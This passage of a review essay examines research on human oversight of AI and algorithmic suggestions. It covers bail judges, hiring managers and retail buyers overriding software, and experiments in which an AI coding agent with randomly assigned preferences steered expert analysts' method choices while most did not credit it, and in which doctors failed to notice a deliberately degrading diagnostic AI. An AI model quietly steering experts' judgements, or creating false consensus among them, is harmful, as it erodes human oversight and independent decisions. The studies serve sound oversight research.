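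That makes the low relevance score surprising, because a report that the user has steered should at least be about what the user wanted. The score may be low because the students' interests changed along the way. In an example from the study, a user began by asking about interfaces that make language models easier to interpret, and ended by asking which fields the researchers in that area had moved to. The rating scale defined relevance partly by the original question, so a report that followed the user's changing interests could lose points.

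A second test used 22 difficult web search questions with known answers, so the results did not depend on taste. Deep Cognition answered 9 of them (40.9%) without help, 10 (45.5%) with four participants who had a middle-school level of knowledge, and 16 (72.7%) with four at graduate level. These results are the best evidence among these studies that human intervention can improve the content of a result. They also suggest that the controls do little for people who lack the knowledge to use them well.

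But the groups were tiny, and the researchers did not report how many questions the graduate-level participants could have answered with an ordinary search engine. Some of the improvement may have come from answers that participants would have found anyway. The agents in the comparison date from 2025, and a current agent would probably answer more of the questions alone, which would leave less for a user to add.

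The students intervened most when the agent asked about scope, when they knew of a useful source, and when the agent reached a page that deserved a closer look. They mostly left it alone while it reasoned and summarised. One student assumed that the AI would find the useful information on a page by itself. Leaving this work to the agent is a sensible way to save effort, but omissions may go unnoticed, as they may in SmartBook's summaries.

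### Guiding a system that runs its own experiments

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, a system that takes a project from a field of study to a finished scientific paper. PaperClaw gathers papers, datasets and code, drafts an idea and splits it into hypotheses that experiments can test. For each hypothesis, it sets in advance what result would count as support, then runs the experiment and records a verdict. A positive verdict can lead to at most two follow-up hypotheses. PaperClaw continues until it judges that it has enough evidence for a paper, runs out of hypotheses or reaches its limit on the number of tests.

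A person can step in at any stage to narrow the field, propose a hypothesis, question a result or ask for a new draft. The timing of an edit matters here in a way it doesn't in ReSpark. Deleting a chart late in the work may do no harm, but deleting a hypothesis because its experiment failed would mislead readers about how well the idea had done. PaperClaw forbids relaxing the criteria once results are in, and it keeps a map of every hypothesis and its verdict. However, it ends by selecting the strongest supported hypotheses for the paper, so failed tests could be left out even if no person removes them. Whoever reviews the draft should compare it with the map and restore any failures that readers need to know about.

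In the developers' evaluation, a language model judged that PaperClaw produced strong papers both on its own and with human guidance. This does not show that guidance improved the papers. To measure that, researchers would need to compare guided and unguided runs on the same topics, because some topics are much easier to turn into a paper. They would also need expert reviewers, since an automated judge may give a high score to a clear, well-organised paper even if its experiment was not worth doing.

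Average scores could also hide the cases where guidance is most useful. PaperClaw sets a hypothesis aside if the available computers cannot test it, but a researcher might know of a test that needs less computing power and would let the project continue. If an evaluation scores only finished papers, the unguided average leaves out projects that fail without help.

### Better suggestions, better editing or a closer fit

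Users may prefer their final report because the tool suggested better material, because their own edits improved it, or because those edits brought it closer to what they wanted without making it better for other readers. Measuring each effect requires a different comparison.

| Effect | Comparison that would measure it | Closest study |
|---|---|---|
| Better suggestions | The same editing controls with and without suggestions, rated by outsiders | Privy |
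| Better editing | The same draft with and without the user's changes, rated by outsiders or checked against known answers | Deep Cognition's 22 questions |
| Closer fit | The user's rating of the changes set against an outsider's rating of the same changes | None |

People rated their own plans higher after using RiskLens, which could reflect any of these effects or just a second attempt at the task. The same uncertainty applies to the satisfaction scores for InterDeepResearch. If users' ratings had risen more than outside experts' ratings, the difference would have been a rough measure of fit.

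Editing a report to suit its user can improve it. The headhunter's report is for the headhunter, who can judge reasonably well whether it includes the right people. A privacy assessment also has to protect the people whose data the product will collect, and they don't edit it. If a team removes an awkward risk, the assessment may suit the team better but protect those people less. Satisfaction scores are therefore much better evidence of quality for a personal research tool than for a risk assessment.

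As with suggested lists, editing helps less when the draft is already good. Deep Cognition's users had plenty to improve, but the same half-hour of work might have improved Gemini's reports only a little. When a study finds a large benefit from editing, the main reason may be that the draft was weak.

Developers could separate the first two effects with fairly little extra work by saving each draft before the user changes it and asking the same blinded raters to score both versions. In Privy's evaluation, 13 experts already rated the finished assessments. They would have needed more time to rate the raw suggestions, and the evaluation would have needed some way of making the two versions look alike.

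## Shop buyers, hiring managers and judges: overrides checked against results

Even blinded raters can disagree about whether an edit improved a draft. In some kinds of work, later events help show whether an override was right. Researchers have checked shop buyers' overrides against sales, hiring managers' against how long new employees stayed, and bail judges' against whether defendants came to court. These people were not writing reports, but like an analyst who disagrees with a recommender, they had to choose between the software's judgement and their own.

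### Buyers who kept products flagged for removal

The closest match to list editing is an experiment at a US retailer of replacement car parts. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the retailer's buyers increased its profits by overruling its software.

The buyers decide which parts the stores stock. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and customers who need one will rarely wait for a back order. Stores therefore hold many parts that seldom sell. The company built a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and product histories to forecast demand for each part in each store, and flagged poor performers for removal. Buyers could keep a flagged part and did so more than half the time, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*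 (2021), an account of the study from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer. The tool did not propose new products, so the experiment concerns only overrides that restored an item the software would have removed.

Normally nobody can see what a removed part would have earned. To find out, the retailer spent 12 months following the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignoring them in others chosen at random. A part that the tool had flagged for removal and a buyer had kept could be on sale in one store and gone from another. Because the stores were chosen at random, the difference in profit between the two groups is good evidence of the overrides' effect.

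Overrides lowered profit by 5.77% across more than 30,000 products. They raised profit by more than 23% on products still new to the market, but lowered it on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The tool had little sales history for a new part, but buyers could learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and get the parts from manufacturers, so manufacturers learn which parts are in demand before ordinary retailers do. The researchers' interviews indicated that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. This explanation is plausible, though the experiment did not vary who talked to suppliers. For an older part, the sales history probably already reflects most of what a supplier could add.

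Recommenders for reports can be weak on new subjects, as the National Library of Medicine's software is on new index terms. A specialist who follows the field may recognise a new subject much earlier than the recommender does.

The size of the loss is less likely to carry over. A slow-selling part takes up shelf space that a better one could use, while an unnecessary source in a report may waste only a minute of the reader's time. The experiment also did not test how well buyers spot gaps in a range, since every override concerned a product the company already stocked.

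### Managers who hired against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied the decisions managers happened to make because, unlike the retailer, they could not choose at random which overrides to honour. The 15 firms in the study had introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality, reasoning and responses to situations at work, and software used their answers to rate them green (most promising), yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data include about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires by 445 managers after testing began.

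The main measure of success was how long a hire stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because new workers spent their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. The test provided useful information. Introducing it lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, and among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

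Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who often hired against the test with managers who rarely did. For each manager, they counted the pairs in which the manager hired one applicant and passed over another with a better rating, and divided that count by the largest number of such pairs possible with the same applicants and vacancies. They could not simply count yellow and red hires, because a manager with no green applicants has to hire a yellow or red one.

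Suppose three greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which counts as two exceptions. The maximum is twelve, which would result from hiring both reds, each over six better-rated applicants. The manager's exception rate is 2/12, or 17%. The average in the data was 22%.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% to 7% shorter. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter at an average location, but by only about 9% where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher.

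The data show whom managers hired but not who received offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened.

They also compared applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. If managers had seen hidden strengths in those reds, the reds should have stayed longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer than the yellow, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

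These results are averages, so some individual exceptions may have been wise. The managers were recruiters who generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Many analysts have the same problem because they seldom find out whether a source they removed would have mattered to the reader. But an indexer or systematic reviewer can read the document they are judging, which usually gives them much better evidence than a recruiter has. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's impressions may be more useful when the job is complex.

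### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these decisions in a large US city, where judges must by law release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommends release or detention. The judge receives the recommendation in a report that also includes facts the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness.

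The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A strict judge may see less misconduct than a lenient one because the strict judge releases only the safest defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would get the same result.

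The harder problem is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them, and the algorithm would have released some of them. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift:

1. They took all the defendants with risk scores up to a certain cutoff. Thanks to the rota, each judge had seen a similar mix of these people.
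2. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. They plotted the judges on a graph, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of misconduct if everyone in the group had gone free, which is what would happen under the algorithm with that cutoff.
4. They repeated the process with other cutoffs, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.

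The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the roughly 80% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the extension is short because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. A more cautious version produced similar results. It extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and, beyond that point, assumed the best case for the judges.

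About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked that number at random, though the margin of error is wide.

Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the two figures imply that only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. If the estimates are right, the judges as a group detained safer people than they released.

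The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates are too noisy to identify each of these judges reliably. But judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so luck cannot explain all the variation.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to find out what the better judges did differently. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Years of experience, a law degree and political party did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

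The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts that the algorithm used. The two models would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct. The stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the gap between the groups seems to come from how the judges used other information.

Weaker judges were especially reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing than stronger judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict misconduct. After a hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rate hardly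 changed. In a survey, stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and weaker judges put more on demographic facts such as race.

This explains only part of the difference. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, so most of their additional information should have been in the report. Yet the imitations' results changed only slightly when the researchers included those facts. It remains unclear what the stronger judges were noticing.

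Organisations that edit lists face the same problem of missing outcomes. They may later discover that an item on the list was wrong, but they rarely check the items an analyst removed. An office that assigns documents to analysts by rota could adapt the bail method, using the analysts who remove the fewest items to estimate how many good items the others remove. It would still need a reliable way to judge the items analysts kept.

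### Students who changed a language model's stock orders

In all three settings, the software applied fixed rules or statistical patterns. A language model can also use a written product description or the time of year, which might leave less for a person to correct. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a classroom experiment with 69 participants.

Participants ordered stock for products with demand taken from a fashion retailer's past sales. In each period, a standard formula calculated an order from past demand and the expected delivery time. In one version of the game, the participant saw the formula's recommendation and chose the final order. In another, a language model revised the formula's order and explained its reasoning before the participant chose the final order. In a third, the model placed the orders and the participant could give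 it advice every four periods. Each participant played up to three games, each in a different version.

The score is a player's profit divided by what the player would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock. Players therefore can't realistically reach a score of 1.

| How the order was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula, then a person | 0.466 |
| Formula, then the language model | 0.482 |
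| Formula, then the language model, then a person | 0.534 |
| Formula, then the language model, with a person's occasional advice | 0.464 |

Letting a person make the final decision raised the score by about 11% over the language model's own orders. This gain contrasts with the average shortfall Vaccaro and colleagues found. Occasional advice did no better than letting the model order on its own, so participants seem to have needed control over individual orders.

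Participants changed orders most in three situations. After a sudden jump in demand, their orders often differed widely from the model's recommendation. In summer they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. In the third game, some deliveries never arrived. The formula kept counting these as incoming stock, so its orders were too small. The language model sometimes failed to correct this, and participants ordered more.

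These patterns show when people intervened, but Baek and colleagues did not work out how much each kind of change earned. They asked whether participants using the language model did better than the model alone and better than they could have done without it. The average gain was clear for one product but too small to distinguish from zero for the other two.

Averages can hide individual gains, so the researchers also calculated the minimum share of participants who must have gained from working with the language model. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so they compared the two groups' scores. Suppose 80% of people would score below a certain level without the model's help, even if they could swap their own result for the model's. If only 20% score below that level when they work with the model, at least 60% must have gained. By this method, the minimum was 30%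 to 60% of participants, depending on the product.

The participants played a short game in class and saw the results of their orders as they went. An analyst editing a report usually gets no such feedback.

### What makes an override useful

Hoffman and colleagues use a simple model that helps to connect these results. Suppose a manager ranks applicants by

U = (1 − w)·q + w·b

where q is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that attracts the manager, and w is the weight the manager gives to b. The b term can represent a personal preference, such as a shared hobby, or a mistaken belief about what makes a good worker. The manager cannot observe q directly and has to estimate it from the test and the interview.

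Managers will overrule the test more often if their interviews reveal more about q, and also if w is large. Better information improves the hires, while a larger w makes them worse, so the number of overrides does not show whether they are useful. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something relevant, those who did so most often should have made the best hires. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite, so many of the overrides must have come from preferences or mistakes.

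The information also has to be strong enough to outweigh the software's record. In a yes-or-no decision where both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing the software's answer helps only if that answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If the software is right in a share p of cases, the evidence for an override must be more than p/(1 − p) times as likely to appear when the software is wrong as when it is right.

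| Share of cases in which the software is right | How many times likelier the evidence must be when the software is wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | More than 1.5 |
| 80% | More than 4 |
| 95% | More than 19 |

A vague doubt might justify an override in the first row, but in the last row the doubt would have to be remarkably reliable. Overrides can therefore improve results for new products in two ways. Buyers know more about these products than the sales data show, and the software is probably less accurate, so weaker evidence is enough. This also fits another result from the bail study. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's algorithm with a more accurate one, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

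The same calculation applies to removing an item from a suggested list, with the list's precision as p. In the National Library of Medicine's review of 185 articles, 88% of the terms that its newest software assigned were acceptable. An indexer with no other reason to doubt a term should therefore remove it only on evidence that is more than seven times as likely to appear for a bad term as for a good one. The evidence should be stronger still if losing a good term does more harm than keeping a bad one.

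Economists often call information that a person has and the software lacks "private information". An override can help even without it. In the inventory experiment, participants had essentially the same facts about stock, deliveries and demand as the language model, and improved on its orders partly because they interpreted those facts differently. An analyst can likewise improve the software's output by noticing something in a document that the software processed but did not use.

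This second kind of advantage is likely to shrink as models improve. A better model can infer from the delivery record that an order is lost, but it cannot use a buyer's conversation with a supplier unless somebody records it. Kushwaha and Kesavan suggest that buyers might choose which products to carry and let the algorithm distribute them among stores. Buyers would then contribute their knowledge of the market without having to review every store's stock. The experiment did not test this arrangement.

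### Were they pursuing other goals?

An override that looks like a mistake may serve a purpose that the researchers did not measure. A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave the job sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues checked this using hourly output records for about 62,000 workers. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small advantage. The data do not cover other qualities, such as how pleasant someone is to work with.

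The objection is weaker for bail, because the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, but 91% of them did worse than the algorithm even when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the result either. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more evenly than the algorithm would have, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

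Judges may also be protecting themselves. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

A recommendation can also make a risky decision easier to defend. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright interprets this as evidence that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can share the blame if they followed a recommendation, but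 may have to answer for the decision alone if they overrode it.

The objection is stronger for reports, because no single figure measures what a reader wants from a report as closely as profit measures what a retailer wants from its stock. An analyst may keep a source that adds little to the forecast because the reader is certain to ask about it. That is a good reason for an override, even though it would not improve the score on a test of accuracy. A product team that deletes an embarrassing privacy risk is also pursuing a goal that the test leaves out, but a bad one. A written reason for each important override would help other people tell good overrides from bad ones.

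## Two experiments of 2026 on whether experts resist AI suggestions

Retail buyers, hiring managers and bail judges often overruled their software, and on average the results were worse. Experts can also make the opposite mistake of accepting suggestions too readily. Two experiments published in late 2026 tested for this. In one, statistical analysts chose between two defensible methods. In the other, doctors and medical students classified heart sounds with software that was getting worse.

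### A coin flip chose the agent's opinion

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the first experiment. Its summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), starts from the common assumption that experts who leave the coding and calculation to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

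Each participant acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), Greenfields subsidised a voluntary advisory service for farms, and its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted to see productivity rise by about 3% to 4%. Participants analysed the cooperative's data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then submitted an estimate of the service's effect, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

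The analysts had to make four choices of method, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. These choices could change the answer. For example, if the service raised harvests and costs by the same proportion, it would look successful when measured per hectare but useless when measured per dollar. The last column of the table, taken from *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* on the Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA, shows how often analysts chose the option their agent favoured.

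| Choice | First option | Second option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Compare productivity levels, with adjustments | Compare changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only | 81% |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option, but it was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

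The coin flip makes it possible to separate the agent's influence from agreement that would have occurred anyway. If the agent had argued for its usual preference, analysts might have agreed simply because they had learned the same methods. Suppose 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare and ignore the agent. When the coin makes the agent favour yield per hectare, 80% of them will match it, and when the coin makes it favour the other option, 20% will. The average is 50%, and it would be the same whatever share of analysts preferred yield per hectare. Any agreement well above 50% must therefore come from the agent's influence.

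Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Some analysts had already chosen a side before the agent presented its argument. According to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, these analysts switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The 6% is a useful baseline because people sometimes change their minds without anyone arguing against them.

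凤凰网 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence. But the experiment had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

### The final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the recommendation itself, and this preference seemed to matter less. 54% of analysts recommended extending the service to all farms when the agent favoured doing so, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing the service.

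The paper's main estimate of this effect is 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian account of the experiment, notes that the p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.14. The result was stronger before the researchers adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.037, also one-tailed). The agent may well have influenced the recommendation directly, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it influenced the choices of method.

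By this stage analysts had their own estimate to compare with the board's threshold, which gave them a reason to ignore the agent's advice. But the estimate depended on the methods they had chosen. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service, using only the preferences the coin had assigned on the four methods. Their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

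So the agent probably affected the recommendation mostly through the methods. An analyst on guard only against its final advice would have missed much of its influence. The finding needs repeating, since four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and only 50 participants were spread across them.

### How analysts explained their choices

Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. But according to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had those who gave it the leading role.

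When the researchers asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

These two figures are weaker evidence of blind acceptance than they look. The number of good arguments for measuring yield per hectare is limited, and an analyst who chose it alone might have given the same ones. The near-verbatim wording is stronger evidence. People justifying a method normally explain its merits and leave out who proposed it, so the analysts outside the 15% may have known well where their arguments came from.

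Either way, a supervisor who read the justifications would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed. Written reasons are a good way to tell sound overrides from bad ones, but they work less well for accepted suggestions, because an analyst can adopt the agent's reason along with its suggestion. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI.

### Following the agent was not a mistake

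Both options were reasonable for every choice of method, so the 86% is not an error rate. TecnoAndroid argues that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence, which seems right for an individual analyst. An expert with no strong view on how to weight farms could sensibly take a well-informed colleague's advice.

The problem appears when many analysts take advice from the same model. In the experiment, the coin split the agents' preferences evenly between the options, but in ordinary use every copy of a model may favour the same one. Suppose ten teams study the same question, and analysts without AI would divide equally between two methods. If all ten teams use a model that favours the first method, and they follow it 86% of the time, eight or nine of the ten reports will use that method. Readers may mistake this for independent agreement. 凤凰网 reports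 that the researchers warn of such a false consensus.

Systematic reviews have the same weakness if both reviewers consult the same model. Reviews use two people because they make different mistakes, and sharing a model makes that less likely.

Agents may have less influence in practice than they did in the experiment. The researchers deliberately gave them stronger preferences than they would normally show. They also tested only one task, and no real farm depended on the outcome, so analysts had little incentive to argue. Experts would probably resist a clearly bad method more often than a reasonable one, but the experiment did not test that.

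### The 11 analysts who worked without AI

Sixty-one analysts took part altogether, and 11 of them chose to work without an agent.

| | With the agent | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Analysts who made serious errors | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |

The difference in errors is too large to be due to chance, but it does not measure the agent's contribution. The coin flips determined only the agent's preferences. Analysts chose whether to use the agent, and those who declined had less experience on average, as Mediafax points out. These analysts might have been slower and made more mistakes even with an agent.

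Even so, the agent may well have prevented some errors. A programming agent can catch mistakes in the code while also steering the analyst towards the method it suggests, so the same report could have more accurate calculations but less independent judgements.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The second experiment used questions with right answers. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The article calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents, who work under supervision, and 11 experienced doctors.

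The researchers told participants that the AI had scored 96% in earlier testing, but they had scripted its answers to get worse over time. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Each set of ten contained five normal and five abnormal recordings. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

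Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened and gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it makes people work through the evidence before they receive advice.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last, where random guessing would have scored 50%. In the first set, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second set onwards, they did better than the AI but would have done better still without its suggestions. The researchers could tell this from the group that answered before seeing the suggestions, whose unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate during the experiment.

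Few people noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it after the experiment. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

The last set is the least realistic, since working software is rarely wrong every time. It also had two faults, so we can't tell which one affected people more. The sets in which the AI was right 60% and 50% of the time are a better guide to practice, but their conditions were still artificial. The AI's accuracy fell within a single session, the sets always came in the same order, and participants could not examine a patient or look at other test results. Doctors on a ward would have more information to check the AI against, but also less time and more distractions.

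### Why answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues had expected participants who answered first to be better at catching the AI's mistakes. In the last set, that group scored 52% and the other group scored 65%. Individual scores varied so much that this gap could be due to chance, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. The study found no benefit from answering first, but it does not establish that it does harm.

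The AI was wrong on every recording in the last set, so whenever participants in the answer-first group switched to its answer, they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

The researchers tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first answers had fallen by the third set, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may conclude either that the system is faulty or that they are bad at identifying heart murmurs by ear.

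At first, deferring to the AI was reasonable. A doctor who classifies 80% of recordings correctly alone is four times as likely to disagree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right (80% against 20%). If the AI is right 96% of the time, that ratio would have to be more than 24 to justify overruling it, so the doctor should defer. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, a ratio above 1.5 is enough, and the doctor should keep their own answer, but would wrongly defer if they still believed the AI was right 96% of the time.

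The number of disagreements is strong evidence of whether the figure is still correct, unlike a single disagreement. The table shows how many to expect in ten recordings for the same doctor, assuming that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently.

| The AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96%, as advertised | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
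| 0% | 8.0 |

Disagreeing on four recordings out of ten could be bad luck, but chance could not explain the same rate over several hundred. Participants who answered first had all the information they needed to count their disagreements, yet only eight of the 24 noticed the decline when asked, compared with ten of the 24 in the other group. A computer could keep this count without knowing which answers were right. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to spot a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once.

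Even if answering first does not improve the doctor's decision, it leaves a record of what the doctor thought before the AI had any influence. The experiment did not measure this benefit.

In Kunar's mammogram experiment, by contrast, people who searched the image before they saw the software's prompts missed fewer cancers. When people search for several things, they can combine their own finds with the software's, so an independent first search can add to the total. A heart sound is either normal or abnormal, so when the person and the software disagree, one answer has to replace the other. Editing a suggested list involves both kinds of work. Drafting a list first should help analysts find items that the recommender missed, but the heart-sound experiment gives little reason to expect that it will help them reject bad suggestions.

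The Anthropic experiment offers some indirect evidence that having an earlier opinion helps analysts resist the agent's suggestions a little. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and kept their choice in 94% when it agreed. If the coin made the agent agree and disagree equally often, they chose the agent's option about 77% of the time, compared with 86% for all choices. But these analysts were not assigned to form an opinion first. They may have spoken up because they already felt strongly, and people who write down an opinion only because a form requires it might give way more easily.

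### Does experience protect people?

Experience made no detectable difference in the heart-sound study either, but an earlier experiment suggests that it can. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The ratings were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

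| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating, though they still failed more than half the time. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have missed the difference.

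Experience may have helped here because a mammogram contains evidence that a trained reader can use to reject a wrong suggestion. An analyst choosing between two defensible methods has no such evidence, however experienced they are. Every recording in the heart-sound study had a right answer, but the study's 11 experienced doctors were too few to show much about the effect of experience.

### What an accepted suggestion tells us

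An analyst may accept a suggestion because they would have chosen it anyway, because they find the argument for it convincing, because they defer to the software without judging the argument, or because they do not care much which option they take. An ordinary record of accepted and rejected suggestions looks the same in all four cases.

The coin flips in the Anthropic experiment make it possible to separate the first case from the others. If no analyst picked an option just to contradict the agent, then 72% of the choices went whichever way the agent leaned, and the other 28% would have been the same regardless. The coin matched half of those, or 14% of all choices, so analysts accepted 86% of the suggestions in total. About five in six of the accepted suggestions were therefore accepted because the agent made them.

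The coin flips cannot show how many of the influenced analysts were convinced, how many deferred and how many were indifferent. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. One way to find out more would be to have the agent sometimes argue for a clearly wrong method. Analysts who weigh the arguments should mostly reject it, as should those who were indifferent between two good methods, while analysts who defer would tend to accept it.

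The heart-sound experiment came close to this by planting wrong answers. In the last set, 42% of participants' final answers matched the AI's, and all of those were wrong, which the acceptance rate alone doesn't show. Some of the matches were probably mistakes the participants would have made without the AI.

A change in the acceptance rate can be more informative than its level. In the first set, the AI made one mistake in ten, and we can work out from participants' accuracy that they accepted between 71% and 91% of its answers. By the last set, the rate had dropped to 42%. A hospital that tracked acceptance would have had reason to investigate, even though most participants noticed nothing. New staff or harder cases could also cause such a drop.

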